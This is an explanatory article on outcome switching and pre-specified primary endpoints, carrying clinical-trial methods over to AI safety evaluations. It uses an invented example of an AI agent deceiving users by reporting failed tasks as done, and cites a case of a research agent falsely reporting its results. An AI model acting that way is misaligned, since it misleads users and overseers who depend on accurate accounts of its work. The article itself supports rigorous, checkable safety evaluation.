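# Pre-specified primary endpoints and outcome switching in AI safety evaluations

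## What a primary endpoint is and how outcomes get switched

A primary endpoint is the outcome that researchers choose in advance to decide the main claim of their study. The term comes from clinical trials. A trial of a heart drug may record deaths, heart attacks, hospital stays, blood pressure and a dozen other outcomes, and the investigators have to say before they see any data which of these will settle whether the drug works. Outcome switching, also called endpoint switching, happens when the published report leads with a different outcome and does not mention the change.

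Outcome switching can also occur in AI safety evaluations. These evaluations test whether an AI system behaves dangerously or could do so, for example by helping people make weapons, breaking into computer networks, evading human oversight or misleading its users. Most of them produce several numbers, and someone has to choose which one to present as the main result.

### Five ways to count deception

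Suppose a company wants to know how often its AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, deceives its users. The evaluators write 500 office and programming tasks, some of them too hard for the agent. After the agent attempts each task, a simulated user asks how it went. An answer counts as deceptive if it contradicts the log of the agent's actions. The evaluators test both the old version of the agent and the new one, which the company would like to describe as more honest. They could choose from at least five metrics. The results in this example are invented.

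| Metric | What it measures | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge rate | Share of all conversations that a second AI model, the judge, flags as deceptive | 10% | 8% |
| Human rate | Share of all conversations that most of three human readers call deceptive | 7% | 7% |
| Mean severity | Average of the judge's scores from 0 (honest) to 10 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Persistence rate | Share of all conversations in which the agent repeats a false statement when the user questions it | 2% | 3% |
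| False-success rate | Share of failed tasks that the agent reports as done | 25% | 30% |

These numbers can all be correct. The new agent failed 110 tasks and the old one failed 160, so the new agent had fewer failures to hide, but it hid a larger share of them. It therefore looks more honest than the old agent if a company reports the judge rate, and less honest if a critic reports the false-success rate.

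Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network, and its metrics measure how well an explanation of those internals holds up. A researcher might train a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's internal activity as input, to tell deceptive answers from honest ones and report its accuracy. Another might disable the components thought to produce deception and measure how much the deception rate drops. One experiment can easily give a separate result for every layer, threshold and set of test questions.

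### Metrics, endpoints and their ranks

A metric is a rule that turns the raw results of an evaluation into a number. An endpoint, or outcome, is a metric together with the subject, the time and the conditions of the measurement. For example, "the judge rate" is a metric, and it becomes an endpoint once the evaluators specify the version of the agent, the tasks, the tools and the point in the conversation.

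Trialists have learned to be fussy about this. CONSORT is the standard guideline for reporting randomised trials, and Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, break a fully defined outcome into five elements. Their depression example carries over to the deception test without much trouble:

| Element | Depression trial | Deception evaluation |
|---|---|---|
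| Domain | Depression | Deception of the user |
| Measurement | Total score on MADRS, a depression rating scale | The judge's score from 0 to 10 |
| Value for each participant | Change since the start of the trial | Score for the whole conversation, with refused tasks at 0 |
| Aggregation | Share of patients whose score fell by at least half | Share of conversations that score 5 or more |
| Time point | 8 weeks after randomisation | End of the conversation, release version of the agent |

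If a plan leaves one row blank, several endpoints fit it equally well. Such gaps are common. Hopewell and colleagues report that in recent samples from particular medical fields, two thirds of trials still did not completely define their endpoint.

Endpoints are also ranked. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), researchers use the primary endpoint, or a small family of them, to conclude whether a study met its objective. Secondary endpoints, which the plan also names, support or qualify the main claim but do not decide it. All other endpoints are exploratory. An exploratory (or post hoc) analysis does not test a claim that the researchers fixed in advance, so its result can suggest a hypothesis but not confirm one. Still, someone who reads the transcripts may find a kind of deception that nobody had planned to count. One transcript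 is enough to show that the agent can deceive in this way, but measuring how often it does so requires a new test.

Choosing a single primary endpoint makes the claim specific. "The new agent deceives less" could refer to any of the five metrics, so the evaluators would instead claim that "the judge rate over these 500 tasks is lower." The choice also determines how much data the study needs, which is why Hopewell and colleagues tie the sample size calculation to the primary outcome. If the evaluators want an 80% chance of detecting a halving of deception at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula for comparing two proportions gives about 430 conversations per agent for the judge rate, which starts at 10%, and about 2,300 for the persistence rate, which starts at 2%. With 500 tasks, they would have roughly a one in four chance of detecting that persistence had halved.

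When no real difference exists, a test at the 5% level has a one-in-twenty chance of a false positive. That rate applies to a single test chosen beforehand, and it no longer holds if researchers can choose among tests after seeing the results.

### The forms of switching

The crudest form of outcome switching is to drop a planned endpoint. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* compared registered plans with published reports and found that 104 trials had switched primary outcomes, 19 of them by removing one or more. The company in the example would do the same if it left out the persistence rate. A related omission is to report the raw numbers without the analysis. *Reporting bias in medical research* (McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues, 2010) describes two publications on the painkiller rofecoxib in Alzheimer's disease that listed deaths without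 reporting a statistical test and called the drug "well tolerated". The manufacturer's internal analysis of the pooled data from the two trials showed a significant increase in mortality.

Researchers can also add a primary endpoint without disclosing the change. One of the COVID-19 trials had registered time to clinical improvement as its primary outcome, and its report listed death as a second primary outcome. Late additions usually sound reasonable, as death does in a COVID-19 trial, so a reader without the plan is unlikely to notice them. Evaluators who have read the deception transcripts might decide that only lies that cost the user money matter, compute a rate of "costly deception", find that it halved, and report it as if they had planned it from the start.

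Promotion moves a secondary result to the front of a report and the primary result further back, without adding or omitting an endpoint. McGauran and colleagues cite trials of lamotrigine in bipolar disorder whose publications stressed positive secondary outcomes over negative primary ones. If the company had named the human rate as primary, it could report every number correctly but open its announcement with mean severity, which fell, and put the unchanged human rate in an appendix.

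A change of time point is easier to miss because the name of the endpoint stays the same. Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, give the example of a follow-up that moves from 24 hours to 48. Timing can also change in evaluations of an AI agent. Deception in its first answer is a different endpoint from deception anywhere in a twenty-turn conversation, and a version from before the last round of training is not the version that customers get.

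Finally, researchers can change the cut-off or the scoring rule. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists many choices open to experimenters, including adjusting the rules for reading the agent's answers once the results are in, and deciding then whether to retry, exclude or fill in refusals. The treatment of refusals alone can determine whether the company's claim holds. Suppose the new agent declined 100 of its 500 tasks, the old one declined none, and the judge flagged 40 of the new agent's conversations. The new agent's rate is 8% (40 of 500) if refusals count as honest, but 10% (40 of 400), the same as the old agent's, if the evaluators exclude them.

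Changing only the definition of an outcome can change a trial's result. In *Outcome pre-specification requires sufficient detail to guard against outcome switching*, Kahan and Jairath (2018) re-analysed data from TRIGGER, a trial that compared liberal and restrictive blood transfusion policies for patients with bleeding in the upper gut. They analysed one outcome, further bleeding, under eight definitions. The definitions differed in whether they included bleeding that had never stopped or only bleeding that had restarted, whether someone had to see the blood directly or could judge from symptoms, and whether they covered the period to the end of the hospital stay or to day 28. The odds ratio (1 means no difference, and lower values favour the restrictive policy) ranged from 0.94, with no evidence of an effect, to 0.23, with very strong evidence of one. Five of the eight results were statistically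 significant. Two of the definitions differed only in the time point, and the p-value was 0.18 in hospital and 0.002 by day 28.

This was a demonstration, not an accusation against the trialists, whose own definition gave 0.50. It also used a single trial in which only 17 to 69 patients had further bleeding, depending on the definition. Small counts make estimates unstable, and safety evaluations of rare behaviours also have small counts.

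Some forms of outcome switching are much more common than others. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* examined primary and secondary outcomes in 54 trials and found that 57% of the trials had added outcomes, 41% had removed some, 39% had changed the timing, and 13% had changed an outcome from primary to secondary or the reverse.

### Why choosing afterwards misleads

Suppose the new agent is in truth exactly as honest as the old one, and the evaluators compare the two on k independent metrics, each at the 5% level. One metric stays correctly silent with probability 0.95. All k stay silent with probability 0.95^k. So the chance of at least one false finding is

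1 - 0.95^k

which is 23% for five metrics, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. Statisticians call the problem multiplicity, and the chance of at least one false finding among a declared set of tests is the family-wise error rate.

The FDA puts the chance of at least one false positive across ten endpoints at about 22%, rather than the 40% given by 1 - 0.95^k for k endpoints. It counts only false findings in favour of the drug, which make up half of the 5%, so its formula is 1 - 0.975^k. In AI evaluations, the lower figure applies to a company that would announce only an improvement, and the higher one to a researcher who would publish a surprising result in either direction. Both formulas assume that the endpoints are independent, but five metrics computed from the same transcripts are not. The true rate then lies between the single-test rate and the formula's result, and is closer to the single-test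 rate the more closely the metrics agree.

Reporting rates without a significance test does not help. If nothing has changed, the best-looking of five independent metrics will still show an average improvement of about 1.2 standard errors, and the best-looking of ten about 1.5. In the example, the judge rate fell by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.8. Because this was the best-looking of five metrics, the drop is very weak evidence of a real improvement.

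Safety evaluations have a further difficulty, because the welcome result is often finding no increase in bad behavior. Suppose the new agent really is more deceptive, and each of five independent metrics has an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A company looking for a reassuring metric then has a 67% chance (1 - 0.8^5) of finding at least one that misses it. Correcting for false alarms does not reduce this chance.

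### The garden of forking paths

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken think that researchers who choose a test after seeing the data usually don't intend to cheat. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) describes four ways to test data. Researchers may have only one possible test, or they may choose from several before they see the data. They may also fish, which means running every test and reporting the best. In the fourth case, which Gelman and Loken consider normal, researchers run a single test but choose it after looking at the data, and other data would have led them to a different test that was just as reasonable. Gelman and Loken write the result as T(y; φ(y)), where y is the data and φ stands for all the choices about exclusions, coding and comparisons, to show the problem that these choices depend on the data.

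In the deception evaluation, the judge rate might come out higher for the new agent than for the old one. Surprised, the evaluators read the flagged conversations and see that the judge has mistaken a number of jokes for lies. They exclude the jokes, and the rate drops below the old agent's. The exclusion is defensible, but they wouldn't have looked for jokes if the first rate had been low, so they correct only the errors that make the agent look bad. Although they ran one analysis and hid nothing they thought important, their chance of a false finding was still more than one in twenty.

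Even a researcher with a sincere hypothesis can switch outcomes. The psychologist Daryl Bem, who claimed to have found extrasensory perception in students, defended his work by saying that his hypothesis was specific and came from earlier research. Gelman and Loken had no reason to doubt this, but they replied that one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones, and that several other patterns in Bem's data would have passed as confirmation. The hypothesis that a new agent is more honest also corresponds to many statistical hypotheses.

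Gelman and Loken concede that it is somewhat paradoxical to criticise researchers for analyses they never ran. They answer that a p-value is already a statement about data that did not occur, so anyone who reports one has accepted this kind of reasoning. Rubin (2017), in *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*, treats the unused paths as additional tests in potential replications and evaluates four solutions: a stricter significance threshold, preregistration, sensitivity analyses, and abandoning this framework of hypothesis testing. Gelman and Loken note that the problem shrinks when real differences are large, samples are big and measurement is precise. If the judge rate had gone from 10% to 60%, for example, it would matter little when the evaluators chose that measure.

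### Declared changes, and how readers can tell

Investigators sometimes have good reasons to change an endpoint, and the change is outcome switching only if they don't declare it. Hopewell and colleagues reproduce an example from a trial whose primary endpoint was death from any cause. The monitoring board found in a masked analysis that fewer patients had died than the investigators predicted. The trial could not reach its planned power, so the steering committee added a second primary endpoint that combined death with hospital admission for heart disease. The trial's report explained all of this. CONSORT permits such a change as long as the authors state it and give the reason. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019), an audit of trials in five leading medical journals, therefore counted declared changes as correct reporting.

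Even an undeclared change does not prove bias. In *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026) point out that whether a change indicates bias depends on when and why it was made and how it relates to the results. They also cite a 2009 study in which 19 of the 23 discrepancies that could be assessed favoured a statistically significant result. The sample is small, but such a lopsided split is unlikely to be due to chance. Researchers rarely declare these changes. Holst and colleagues found changed primary outcomes in 161 of 292 German trials (55%), and only two of the 161 publications mentioned the change. Many of the changes were minor, but in 23% of the trials an outcome had been added, dropped or switched between primary and secondary.

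Readers need a dated plan to catch the remaining outcome switches. Preregistration means filing that plan where others can later check it, before the data exist or before anyone has seen them. Clinical trials usually use a public register such as ClinicalTrials.gov, and since 2004 an influential group of medical journal editors has had a policy of considering only trials that registered before enrolling their first participant. Investigators can update most entries later, so readers need to check the older versions as well as the current one. In 14% of the trials that Holst and colleagues sampled, the latest version matched the publication and only the older versions showed that the outcome had changed.

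A register entry is short and often vague about the analysis, so the statistical analysis plan specifies how the researchers will analyse the data, including exclusions, tests and decision rules. Hopewell and colleagues want the trial's steering committee to approve the plan before the dataset closes for analysis. The FDA wants no changes to the plan after unblinding, when the people who make the analysis choices can see which results belong to which group.

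Blinding in a clinical trial hides which group each patient is in from some or all of the patients, doctors, outcome assessors and analysts. AI evaluators can blind their analysts with little effort. A colleague replaces the version names in the transcripts with A and B, and the evaluators decide on the cut-off, the exclusions and how to treat refusals before they learn which agent is the new one. They can't tell whether the new agent did better or worse, but they can still see the size of the difference, so an evaluator who wants a striking result can pick whichever metric separates A from B the most.

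## Evidence that AI evaluations leave room to choose the metric afterwards

The deception example was invented, and it gave the company only five metrics to choose from. Real evaluators have many more options, but that doesn't mean they abuse them. There is good evidence that evaluators can choose their metric and settings after seeing results, and that some results depend heavily on those choices. There is hardly any evidence on how often evaluators actually switch.

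### The choices open to an evaluator

Vaccaro lists 31 choices that researchers make in experiments with AI agents and describes how someone could adjust each one until the expected result appears. The table applies the list's seven groups to the deception evaluation.

| Group | Some of the choices | In the deception evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Family, version, sampling settings, limit on the length of answers | Give the new agent more room to reason than the old one |
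| Tools and surroundings | Memory, software tools, standing instructions | Let the agent reread its own log before it reports, or not |
| Prompt | Wording, worked examples, order of instructions | Have the user ask "How did it go?" or "Did every step succeed?" |
| Design | Tasks, number of runs per condition | Drop the tasks that neither agent can do |
| Reading of answers | Parsing, refusals, retries | Rerun the conversations that the judge could not score |
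| Analysis | Outcome, averaging, statistical test, exclusions | Report mean severity in place of the judge rate |
| Reporting | Which models, prompts and pilot studies to mention | Leave out a pilot in which the new agent did worse |

Sampling settings control how randomly a model picks each next word. Like most items on the list, they have no obviously correct value, so an evaluator can defend several. The choices also multiply, so twelve wordings of a prompt, three models, three sampling settings, three ways to treat refusals and five metrics already give 1,620 versions of one experiment.

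Vaccaro thinks that ordinary machine learning benchmarks leave less room to choose the metric afterwards, because everyone uses the same questions and scoring rule. Researchers can also keep a benchmark's test questions away from the model until the end. A behavioural experiment has no such safeguard, because the experiment is itself the evaluation and researchers usually write the prompts for that experiment.

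Vaccaro's main argument is that experiments with AI agents are quick and inexpensive to repeat. Psychologists also have considerable freedom in their analyses, but she thinks experiments with AI agents offer far more. Psychologists have to recruit people, pay them and get ethical approval, so they can't try fifty versions of an experiment. With an AI agent, another version takes seconds and costs pennies. An AI evaluator who dislikes a result can often rerun the whole experiment in an afternoon, whereas clinical trialists can recompute an outcome from data they already hold but can't rerun the trial that quickly. The paper need not mention the abandoned runs. For example, researchers can report results for GPT-4 without saying that they also tried Claude and Gemini.

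The economist John Horton and colleagues write that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of registering it in advance. They argue that anyone who doubts a result can run the experiment again. Vaccaro answers that low cost makes it easier to try many versions without disclosing them, and that preregistration restores a constraint that cost used to impose. She points out that re-analysing published studies is also nearly free, and that researchers who do so now widely accept registration. She also argues that published code lets others repeat only the version that worked, and that busy reviewers rarely look for the versions that didn't.

 

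Outsiders often cannot rerun safety evaluations. They cannot test a model that a company has not released, and companies often keep the prompts for dangerous topics private.

### How far results depend on the choice

To show how much the settings can matter, Vaccaro ran an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just heard. She combined nine models, three standing instructions, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of delivering the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. For each of the 2,430 resulting specifications, she computed an anchoring index, which is 0 if the anchor has no effect and typically 0.3 to 0.6 in people.

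The results ranged from below zero, meaning estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1, meaning a stronger effect than people usually show. A researcher could therefore report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring, and defend the settings in each case. Testing several models does not remove the problem, because nine models give 84 possible sets of three, and a researcher could pick a favourable set and claim "consistent evidence" across three models.

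Vaccaro used the same index throughout, so the experiment is better evidence about the choice of settings than about the choice of metric. Each specification also covers a single question, whereas a real study would average over several and get a narrower range. Some of the spread may be real, since the nine models may differ in how susceptible they are to anchoring. Vaccaro calls the experiment illustrative and takes no position on whether language models show anchoring. Kahan and Jairath's re-analysis of the transfusion trial shows the effect of endpoint choice more clearly, because it varied only the definition of the outcome.

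Even when the test and metric are fixed, researchers can still choose which training run to report. Training a model uses random numbers, generated from a starting number called the seed. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured what researchers gain if they train with several seeds and report the best run. It scored models by AUC, which is 0.5 for a classifier that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The best of 10 seeds added 0.016 on average, and the best of 100 added 0.026. These gains are small, but so are many of the improvements that papers report. The whole gain is noise, because all seeds estimate the same underlying performance, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. The median dataset had about 1,900 examples, so a test with 500 would roughly double the gain.

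### Private tests on a public leaderboard

The best-documented case of selective disclosure in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site scores the models from these votes using the Bradley–Terry method, which estimates players' strength from who beat whom. The press and the AI industry follow the resulting ranking closely.

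Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed 2 million of these contests. They found that some developers tested several unreleased variants of a model under anonymous names and did not have to publish the scores of the variants they dropped. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested from January to March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. Meta tested another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories.

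Each score is noisy because it rests on a limited number of votes. Publishing only the highest of several scores therefore inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good, just as picking the best-looking of several metrics does. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

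LMArena, which ran the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but a developer who publishes the better of two scores benefits from that noise. The two sides disagree about how large the benefit is. Singh and colleagues simulated it and report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. LMArena objects that they chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and that this spread determines the result. LMArena's own estimate is a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

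The identical copies' scores had margins of error of about ±21 points, which allows a rough check. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points above its true strength. That is more than LMArena's estimate, which assumes more precise scores, but far less than the 100 points in the summary.

LMArena also argues that private testing helps developers find their best model, and that new votes after release remove the bias. Both arguments are persuasive if the developer releases the variant it tested. The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that favoured a few companies, while LMArena says it published its rules in March 2024 and lets any developer submit as many variants as capacity allows. Several of the critics work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose this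 conflict of interest.

Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score permanently and to cap the number of private variants, for example at three, but it did neither. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model. A privately tested model's score counts as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. The fresh votes correct the published score, but readers still don't learn how many variants the developer tried.

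Developers in this case chose which model to show, while the metric stayed the same. This is closer to running 27 trials and publishing one than to switching an outcome. Singh and colleagues had no access to the private scores, so they could not show that Meta released its top scorer or how much Meta gained. Still, the case shows that large developers ran many undisclosed tests on a measure that mattered to them commercially. Unlike the scores in this case, a safety score in a developer's own report is not corrected by new votes.

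### What papers and system cards leave out

Developers usually publish their safety results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model and describes its tests. *PREP-Eval*, a proposal by Carro, Burnell and colleagues for planning and registering evaluations, criticises recent cards from some of the largest developers. It found very little in them about why the developers had chosen the reported benchmarks, whether they had run others, or why they had tested some behaviours and not others. Where a card did justify a benchmark, the reason was mostly that the benchmark was popular.

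Carro and colleagues point out that commercial developers have a strong incentive to show their systems in a good light. A developer could report only the benchmarks on which its model does well, compare it only with weaker rivals, or pick the most flattering metric. They object that an outsider can't tell whether the reported results are representative or were chosen to flatter the model. They don't accuse any company of doing this, and they rely on reading a few cards, not on a count.

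Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined 18,574 papers that test language models in medicine, law, programming, education and other fields. They used a language model to extract what each paper disclosed, and could get the full text of about a quarter of them. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering, and turning it on or off can change their scores considerably. Among papers on models with such a mode, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts disclosed whether it was on.

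| What the full text discloses | Share of papers to which it applies |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| All settings that apply to the model | 1.18% |

The last figure rose from 0.60% for papers of 2023 to 3.00% for papers of 2026, so practice is improving, but from a very low base. Papers in top journals do better on some items. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit in which 96.9% of 159 medical papers in such journals named the model version and 49.1% gave the exact prompt. Few of the papers in either audit are safety evaluations, and omitting a setting is no sign of bad faith. But if a paper does not say whether reasoning was on, the researchers could have tried both settings and reported either one without readers knowing.

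Statistical tests are also rare. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16.0% used statistical tests. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) reviewed 672 programming benchmarks and found at least 205 without repeated experiments. Without repeated runs or a margin of error, readers can't judge whether a favourable result is larger than the noise. When researchers compute no p-values, auditors also can't check for a suspicious number of them just below 0.05, which can reveal selective reporting in fields that rely on significance tests.

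### Whether evaluators in fact switch

A result can depend on analysis choices without any outcome switching. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) used AI agents to redo published empirical studies under alternative, equally defensible choices. In one study, only the published way of constructing the sample gave a significant result among the variants examined. In another, the published paper omitted a test that had appeared in an earlier public version, and the test still showed no effect when the agents repeated it. Both findings look suspicious, but the paper does not infer selective reporting or intent, because researchers can have many reasons for preferring one specification or dropping a test.

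Published results may not reveal cherry-picking. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studied a common way of explaining an AI system's decision, which is to describe a change to the input that would have altered it, such as a higher income on a loan application. Many such explanations usually fit one decision, so a company can pick the one that suits it. The hand-picked explanations scored much like ordinary ones on standard quality measures, often near the middle of the range, because random variation between runs was larger than the effect of the picking. The paper concludes that reducing the hidden choices is better than trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards.

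AI agents now carry out experiments and write them up, and their logs record every step, which makes misreporting much easier to find. *RIDAR* (2026), which presents a system for detecting breaches of research integrity by such agents, classed 1,541 of 3,964 confirmed findings as manipulated reporting, the largest category. In one case, an agent combined several image classifiers and checked its selection on 40 random resamples of the data, then changed the combination without repeating the check. Its report said that the core classifiers had appeared in more than 90% of the resamples, although two of them had appeared in only 62.5% and 55%. This is false reporting, not the switching of a planned endpoint, and the count doesn't give a rate per experiment. Such misreporting still matters to evaluators who leave the analysis and write-up to an agent.

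Measuring outcome switching requires comparing dated plans with the papers that followed, as researchers in other fields have done. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity* (2024) collects their results. Between 59% and 93% of preregistered psychology studies departed from their plan at least once, as did 84% of articles in neuroscience and 87% of trials in exercise oncology. These figures cover every part of a plan, and most include departures that the researchers disclosed, so they are not rates of outcome switching.

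Nobody appears to have published a comparable audit for evaluations of AI models. A few AI papers compare their analyses with their original plans. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), a study of long-term memory in AI agents, lists each preregistered analysis alongside any recorded deviation. It kept its registered headline measure and labels one comparison as a later addition. The plan's timestamps were withheld to keep the authors anonymous, so readers could not yet check them.

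Gringras and Salahshoor list more deviations. They extracted data with a much cheaper language model than the one they had registered, left two planned variables out of an analysis, and continued past two checkpoints where their plan required them to stop. They had registered abstracts as their only source and added the full texts later, but they kept the 2.2% from abstracts as the primary result and labelled the 21.2% from full texts as secondary. This disclosure is useful, but researchers who publish a list of their own deviations are unlikely to be typical.

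The rate of outcome switching in AI evaluations is unknown. The 55% that Holst and colleagues found in German clinical trials can't be used as an estimate, because those trials had registered a primary outcome that an auditor could compare with the publication. An AI evaluator who never named a primary metric cannot switch it in the strict sense, but can choose one after seeing every result.

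## Choosing the primary metric for a safety claim

A safety claim usually begins as a sentence such as "the new agent is no more deceptive than the old one." To test it, evaluators have to choose one quantity to measure and decide how large an increase they would still accept.

### The estimand

In clinical trials, the estimand is the exact quantity that a study aims to estimate. *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the FDA's edition of an international guideline, advises investigators to define the estimand before they design the trial. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from the estimator (the statistical method) and the estimate (the number that the method produces).

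An estimand has five attributes: the population, the treatments compared, the endpoint for each participant, the summary that compares the groups, and the handling of intercurrent events. An intercurrent event happens after treatment starts and either changes what a measurement means or makes it impossible to take. Kahan and colleagues give the example of FLO-ELA, a trial of two ways to give fluids during emergency bowel surgery. Some patients' operations are cancelled after randomisation. The fluids can't affect these patients, so including them pulls the measured difference towards zero. The investigators therefore chose to estimate the effect in patients who would have surgery whichever group they were assigned to.

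In an AI evaluation, the most common intercurrent events are refusals and crashes. The guideline offers five strategies for handling them, and with each one, evaluators answer a different question about the refused tasks in the deception example.

| Strategy | In a trial | For refusals in the deception evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the outcome whether or not the event occurred | Score what the agent told the user, so an open refusal is honest |
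| Composite | Make the event part of the outcome | Count a refusal as a failure, like a deception |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the outcome if the event had not occurred | Estimate how often the agent would deceive if it attempted every task |
| While on treatment | Use the outcome up to the event | Score only the turns before the refusal |
| Principal stratum | Study only patients who would avoid the event under either treatment | Study only tasks that both agents would attempt |

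The company got deception rates of 8% and 10% by handling 100 refusals in two different ways. If the claim is about how often customers will be deceived, a treatment-policy estimate fits, because a refused customer has not been deceived. The FDA suggests reporting how often the event occurred alongside such an estimate, which here means publishing the refusal rate. If the claim is about honesty during work, it fits better to compare the agents on the principal stratum, the tasks both would attempt. Trialists can't directly observe the equivalent group of patients, since each patient usually gets one treatment, but AI evaluators can give both agents the same tasks and see which tasks both attempt.

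The false-success rate has a related flaw. It covers only failed tasks, and the two agents failed different sets of tasks. The 110 tasks the new agent failed may be harder than the 160 the old one failed, which could explain the rise from 25% to 30%. Comparing the agents only on tasks that both failed would remove most of this problem.

Evaluators also need a rule for crashes. If their server goes down, the result is missing data, and they can rerun the task. But if the agent deletes a file it needs and can't continue, a rerun would hide a failure that would also happen to a customer.

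Written out in full, the company's estimand might read:

> The primary metric is the probability that an agent makes a false statement about its work and repeats it when the user questions it, measured as the difference between the release version of the new agent and the version now on sale. The population is office and programming tasks of the kind customers submit. Both agents have file access, a code interpreter and the standard instructions, and run behind the company's usual safety filters. An open refusal counts as honest. The evaluators score a run as it stands if the agent halts it, and repeat the run if their own equipment interrupts it. Each agent attempts each task once at the default sampling settings, and all tasks have equal weight.

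This is the persistence rate from the first example, with the missing details added. Each clause could have been specified differently. The filters, for example, are part of the product, not the model, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry body, recommends testing both the model and the full system. The two tests have different estimands, so a claim about one doesn't carry over to the other.

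### Direct harms and surrogates

This estimand concerns agents deceiving a simulated user, but the company wants to know about deception of real users. Deception of a simulated user is therefore a surrogate, an outcome that researchers measure in place of the one they care about. Surrogates are quicker or cheaper to measure, but they can be badly misleading.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a famous medical example of a misleading surrogate metric. Heart attack survivors with many extra heartbeats were known to be at higher risk of sudden death, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. CAST tested whether this saved lives, and randomised only patients in whom the drugs did suppress them. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal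 Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991). The drugs reduced the number of extra beats but more than doubled the death rate, through some harmful effect that this number did not capture.

CAST doesn't show that surrogates are useless. Heneghan, Goldacre and Mahtani (2017), in *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients*, accept blood pressure as a well-established surrogate but complain that researchers seldom check whether the surrogates they use are valid. In an analysis of 626 trials, 17% had a surrogate as primary outcome, and only a third of those discussed its validity. Evidence for or against a surrogate also comes from a particular population, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors stretched CAST's result to heart conditions that the trial never studied.

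For the worst harms, AI evaluators have to use proxy tasks as surrogates, because they can't let a model help build a weapon to see whether the weapon works. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out that failure at a proxy task is reassuring only if success at it is necessary for the real harm. Otherwise, an attacker could cause the harm another way, and a model that failed the test might still be dangerous. They want developers to state this assumption and defend it to outside experts. They think developers can defend it for human misuse, at least where evaluators understand the threat as well as attackers do. They don't see how to defend it for AI systems that act on their own and may find routes nobody has considered.

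Biology benchmarks are better evidence of low risk than of high risk. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the tests that developers use to judge whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Many are sets of exam questions. Ho and Berg consider a low score a good sign that the model adds little risk, but a high score highly ambiguous, because answering questions about laboratory work is far from doing it. Such a benchmark can support the claim that a model lacks the knowledge, but it is a poor primary endpoint for the claim that a model is dangerous.

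Even a direct count of harmful answers is a surrogate if the test prompts differ from real ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two standard sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. The test requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This gap is expected because the test prompts were written as attacks, and there seems to be no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. But a clean result on the test prompts does not limit how high the failure rate in use could be, unless the evaluators can argue that the two are linked.

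### What to count, and who counts it

A composite endpoint combines several events, as when a heart trial counts deaths, heart attacks and hospital stays together. Counting more events makes the estimate more precise, and 47% of trials reported a composite in a sample of 242 cardiovascular trials cited by Heneghan and colleagues. But the mildest events are usually the most common. Suppose the old agent tells 45 trivial lies and 5 serious ones, and the new agent tells 30 trivial and 10 serious. The composite falls by a fifth while the number of serious lies doubles. A composite is defensible if its parts are about equally bad, or if the plan weights them and requires separate results for each.

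An average failure rate can hide how failures are distributed across tasks. Two agents might both deceive in 2% of runs, the first at random and the second always on the same 2% of tasks. If each attempts every task ten times, the first will deceive at least once on about 18% of tasks (1 - 0.98^10), and the second on 2%. The average is suitable for a claim about ordinary use, but a claim about attackers, who can keep trying until something works, should be based on the worst of many attempts or the worst category of task.

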